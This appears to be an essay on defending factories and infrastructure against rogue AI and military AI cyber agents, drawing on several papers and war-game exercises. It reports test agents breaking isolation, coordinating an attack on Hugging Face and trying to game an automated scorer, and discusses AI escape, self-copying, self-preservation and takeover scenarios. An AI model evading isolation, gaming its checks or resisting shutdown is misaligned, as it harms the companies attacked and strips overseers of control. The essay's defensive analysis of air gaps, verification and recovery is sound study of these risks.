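An AI system could use software to reach whatever state hackers can reach, including order books, shipping records and some of the computers that run machinery. It could also make far more attempts. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) compares the costs of searching for new code-breaking methods. A small team of human experts might spend a million dollars on one promising idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, so even ideas that will almost certainly fail would be worth trying.

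This advantage exists only where ideas are easy to test. Trying a stolen password takes almost no effort, but finding out whether a particular command will wreck a particular furnace is much harder without a similar furnace to practise on.

An AI system could also pay or persuade people. In 1942 Germany needed submarines to land eight saboteurs, but an AI system could look for recruits among a plant's existing workers, who might never learn who had recruited them. Generous and colleagues cite a Swiss experiment in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 per cent of the time. Getting an employee to damage a machine is surely harder than changing an opinion. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, of the American institute RAND, add in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that persuasion may fail and that relying on it makes detection more likely.

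Without machines or people on site, an AI adversary could not occupy a factory, keep repair crews out or replace a failed part in its own servers. It might take over robots and vehicles, but these wear out and need fuel. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) observes that a single armed robot out of control would soon run out of supplies, which makes it more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe.

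### The case that no factory is safe

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, consider military AI cyber agents much more dangerous because, as software, they need no fuel, ammunition or maintenance crews. These are AI systems that plan and carry out network attacks without human direction. Dubber and Lazar divide an attack into seven standard stages, from studying the target to causing the damage, and argue that by mid-2025 specialised AI tools could already carry out the first six with little or no human help. The tools were weakest at deciding what to do with the access they gained, and someone still had to combine them into one system.

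They expect governments to do that work. A government could use such an agent to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water, or to retaliate automatically if an attack cut off its own leaders. Fear of falling behind would tempt it to deploy the agent before testing it fully, and it might then lose control of the agent. The agent might also escape during development.

Copying would make the loss of control hard to reverse. An agent in one data centre is as fragile as a single robot, but one that has spread copies around the world would survive the seizure of any one of them. It could also divide a model among machines in several countries, with spare pieces to keep it working if some machines failed. A model divided in this way would be slow, especially over poor connections. Dubber and Lazar accept this, but call it an engineering problem that well-funded states could probably solve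 within a few years. They think that, in the worst case, removing the agent could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

One of the three objections Dubber and Lazar consider is that AI agents are too fragile to work for long without supervision, since they often fail in unfamiliar conditions. They answer that computer networks are an unusually orderly environment, with fixed formats for every message. WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs of a few hundred kilobytes each, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although neither could adapt. This is good evidence that a simple program can do great damage once, but much weaker evidence that an attack can last, because most of NotPetya's victims were working again within weeks.

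A large model might also give itself away by the amount of data it moves when it copies itself. But in several thefts, including those at the insurer Anthem and the telecoms company AT&T, hundreds of gigabytes left company networks before anyone noticed. A thief has to move the data only once, though, while a model has to keep running to do anything, so whoever pays for the processors and electricity it uses every hour has many more chances to notice.

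The last objection is that governments could ban such agents, as they have limited nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt it, because the agents are cheap and deniable and inspectors could hardly verify a ban. A state that reveals a secret flaw to prove its honesty can no longer exploit that flaw. Code also leaks, as it did when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the U.S. National Security Agency. These are strong reasons to expect some states to cheat, but weaker reasons to reject any agreement, since fewer programmes to build these agents would still mean fewer chances to lose control of one.

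Generous and colleagues add that deterrence, which still gives factories some protection from hostile states, may not work on an AI system, because it has no cities or trade to lose and may not weigh threats as a government does. A system that tries to preserve itself could still lose its computers, but the threat to switch it off is a poor deterrent. Once people knew about the system, they would try to switch it off whether or not it attacked a factory, so it would gain little by holding back.

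### The attack on Hugging Face

The weakest link that Dubber and Lazar identified in 2025 looks much stronger since July 2026. That month, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models.

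Many of the agents had tasks that the test's designers did not realise were impossible, and these agents began to look for ways to cheat. METR found that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. One agent organised much of the effort and, while it was active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Much of this was unnecessary, because the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers.

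Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and read them largely with the help of AI tools, which were often unreliable. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, notes that they did not study how well the safeguards had worked or how far the break-in went. They also left out the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

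The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can organise an attack lasting several days on a company that nobody told them to attack. The shortage of skilled attackers therefore protects industry less than it did. The agents also got past a separation that OpenAI had intended to be complete, so a factory that appears isolated on its network diagram may still be reachable.

The Hugging Face break-in shows much less about physical industry. Hugging Face deals in software and data, and breaking into its computers is a different task from stopping a press or a furnace. The agents also ran on computers that OpenAI supplied, and their activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. An AI system outside human control would have to keep operating after its developer cut off its computers.

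### The attacker's own supply lines

The best argument against Dubber and Lazar is that an AI system runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repair, mostly in buildings that people own and can enter. Germany would have been in a similar position in 1942 if its aircraft plants had been in Ohio. By the definition of sanctuary used for American factories, an AI adversary may not have one either.

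A powerful system would also have difficulty hiding at present. Bollinger and colleagues report that the most advanced AI reasoning happens at a small number of cloud companies, and they consider traffic to those companies the most reliable place to look for a system out of control. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, argues that a rogue system might have to gather computing power from scattered devices, while defenders could give their own AI whole data centres.

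Such a system would have a reason to spare some industry, because without power stations and chip factories it would eventually run short of electricity and replacement parts. This would protect an aircraft plant only indirectly, because the plant uses the same electricity as the system. It would no longer protect anyone once robots could do the maintenance, and Vermeer's worst case assumes a system that can survive without human help.

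The argument from hardware is weaker if the AI has many copies. Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of removing any one copy. They then have about a 37 per cent chance of removing all of them if there are 100, and about one chance in 23,000 if there are 1,000. This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats each search as independent, whereas defenders who learn to recognise one copy will find others like it. But a single surviving copy may be enough to start again if it can find good enough hardware.

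Downloadable models weaken it further, since anyone can run them without a cloud company. Generous and colleagues judged in November 2025 that these models were not far behind the best commercial ones. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system running entirely on privately owned machines would leave far fewer traces for outsiders to find. It would also have fewer chips, and the loss of speed and scale would partly offset the gain in concealment.

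The most serious difficulty is that the defenders rely on the same computers as the AI. A cloud data centre may hold the rogue system on one rack and a car company's orders on the next. Vermeer examined three emergency measures with worldwide effect that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and found serious problems with all of them.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the continental United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also think a war had begun.

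Another measure is to shut down the internet. The easiest target is its naming system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI system could use numerical addresses instead of names. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt for it without the internet.

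Vermeer thinks releasing other AI programs against the rogue one is somewhat more promising. Some could compete with it for computing power, and others could find and delete it. To be effective, the second kind might need so much freedom that people could lose control of it too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI reliably and that prevention matters most. His conclusion applies to a system that has spread, or soon will spread, around the world, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Those measures can probably stop a rogue system while it still runs in a few known places. Once it has spread, it has a poor sanctuary of scattered computers, some of them stolen, but its enemies can attack them repeatedly only by disrupting their own economy.

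Officials might well act too late. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of four exercises that RAND began in spring 2025, in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. The players first learned of a huge network attack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they heard that AI agents out of human control had caused the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

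If China was responsible for the attack, the players wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help at once. They could not easily do both. They agreed that isolating data centres that might be compromised was sensible in either case. But they thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down selected systems, and they lacked a detailed list of the infrastructure that most needed disconnecting. Many doubted that any effective response was possible by the second stage. The scenario contributed a good deal to that doubt, because it had already let the agents spread everywhere.

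### Substitutes for an ocean

The oceans gave American factories protection from damage, time to build and, less reliably, warning. Five barriers might provide some of this today. One is the air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks.

| Barrier | What it protects | Cost in output | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Machinery, from commands sent over a network | Slower orders, design changes and repairs | Someone carries the attack in, or a forgotten connection remains |
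| Manual operation | Simple processes such as pumping and switching | Lower output per worker | Machines need their computers, or staff have lost the skill |
| Dissimilar and dispersed plants | The rest of an industry when one plant stops | Smaller savings from standard methods | The plants share a power grid, a supplier or software |
| Stocks of parts | Assembly lines, when a supplier stops | Little, though stocks tie up money and space | The stock runs out or the design changes |
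| Software proved secure | Programs, from the kinds of flaw the proof covers | Little once installed, but replacing old equipment interrupts work | A stolen password, or a fault the proof did not cover |

An air gap looks most like an ocean because it puts physical space between the attacker and the machinery. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think such barriers could delay and expose even an AI system far more intelligent than any person, since it would still have to obey physics and mathematics. They propose keeping secrets off the network, shielding rooms against radio signals and using codes that no amount of computing can break, though they do not expect any of these measures to be perfect.

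In reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that human attackers have already defeated several of these safeguards, as when Stuxnet crossed the air gap at Natanz. It also objects that hardening could take years, which people may not have if AI improves quickly. Both objections are fair, but air gaps would still be useful. Stuxnet's designers had to do a great deal of work to damage one plant. If air gaps forced an attacker to do as much for every factory, most factories would be safe for some time.

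The reply is more positive about requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI system has a one-in-ten chance of deceiving each of three people, and their judgements are independent, its chance of deceiving all three is one in a thousand. In practice, one forged order from head office might fool all three.

An air gap's larger weakness is that it protects the machines but not the office systems, where most of the recent stoppages began. To keep producing without those systems, a plant would have to bring in orders and designs by hand, check them and keep its own copies. That is practical for a plant making one type of shell for a year, but it would probably reduce output a lot at a car plant that changes its schedule every few hours. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate sections, which is cheaper and at least makes it harder for an intruder to move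 from one section to the next.

Manual operation would leave a network attacker with nothing to control. American factories reached their wartime peak without digital computers, and Ukrainian engineers used manual control to restore power in 2015. But a modern chip or battery factory works to tolerances that people cannot achieve by hand, and in many other plants the workers who knew the old methods have retired. Dubber and Lazar therefore propose manual fallbacks only for essential services such as water and energy, which would run under local human control with paper or offline records. Factories would benefit indirectly, because they could keep their electricity and water while they repaired their own systems. Security guidance has long recommended such fallbacks, but many operators have not paid for them.

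In 1940 dispersal meant building new aircraft plants far from the coast. On a network, distance does little to protect two plants that run the same software. They need to be different as well as distant, so that one flaw does not stop both. Making them different would reduce output considerably, because much of the wartime gain came from repeating one design and method until workers became faster at it. Variety also protects less against AI agents than against human attackers, since thousands of agents could study different plants at the same time.

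Stocks of parts are one barrier, because software cannot delete physical goods. To keep building cars through a five-week stoppage at a supplier, Jaguar Land Rover's British plants would need parts for about 25,000 cars. That is expensive for a carmaker, but losing a month of production in wartime would be much worse. Stocks do not help a plant whose own systems are down. An attacker could also scramble the records of which parts are on which shelves, so someone would have to count the parts periodically.

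### Software that comes with a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a property, for example that no input can make it overwrite the wrong part of the computer's memory. A small, separate program checks every step of the proof. The method was once so laborious that few companies used it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI could make formal verification much cheaper. Kleppmann (2025), a computer scientist, explains in *Prediction* that AI suits the job because, although a language model may write nonsense, the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This matters for defence against AI because the defender does not have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

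A proof can be quite narrow. It might show only that one component of a larger program can never crash with a memory error. That would remove a common route for attackers, but it would not prove that a factory using the program is safe.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends first verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and using other measures for larger ones. Much factory software is larger, older and known only to its supplier. A proof also covers only what someone thought to specify. The criminals who stopped Colonial Pipeline had a valid password, so a verified program would also have let them in.

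Still, a correct proof holds however many agents attack the program and however clever they are. The other four barriers lack this property, as guards become careless and stocks run down. Proof is therefore the closest of the five to an ocean, but it covers very little, and attackers would go around it through people, hardware and unproved code. It would give the most protection in a few places that every attack has to pass, such as the program that separates an office network from a control system.

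### Repairing faster than the attacker returns

None of these barriers would keep out every attack, so it matters a great deal how fast a factory can recover. Fast recovery takes preparation, and many defenders have put off even ordinary backups and manual controls for years. Companies may also be slow to retrain staff and change their habits, delays that an AI adversary would not face.

Quick repair reduces the output lost to repeated attacks. The share lost is the length of each stoppage divided by the sum of that stoppage and the time the plant then runs before the attacker can stop it again. The table does not include the effects of overtime or stocks.

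| Time from restart to the next stoppage | Loss if repair takes five weeks | Loss if it takes five days | Loss if it takes one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 9 per cent | 1 per cent | under 1 per cent |
| 15 weeks | 25 per cent | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Five weeks | 50 per cent | 13 per cent | 3 per cent |
| One week | 83 per cent | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |

A plant that takes five weeks to recover, as Jaguar Land Rover did, would lose a quarter of its output if an attacker stopped it again 15 weeks after each recovery. German aircraft plants lost about the same share to bombing. If the plant could recover in five days, the attacker would have to stop it again about two weeks after each recovery to cause the same loss. Human attackers have rarely stopped the same plant twice in quick succession. AI agents might do so by searching constantly for new ways in, though defenders can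 also use agents to find flaws first and to rebuild systems.

Rebuilding would be slower if every plant in a region needed it at once. The players in the RAND exercises wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care that people could switch to when the main ones failed. In one session they realised that an AI system spread as widely as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised the telephone networks. Even engineers with clean copies of all their software might then be unable to trust phone instructions about which plant to restart first.
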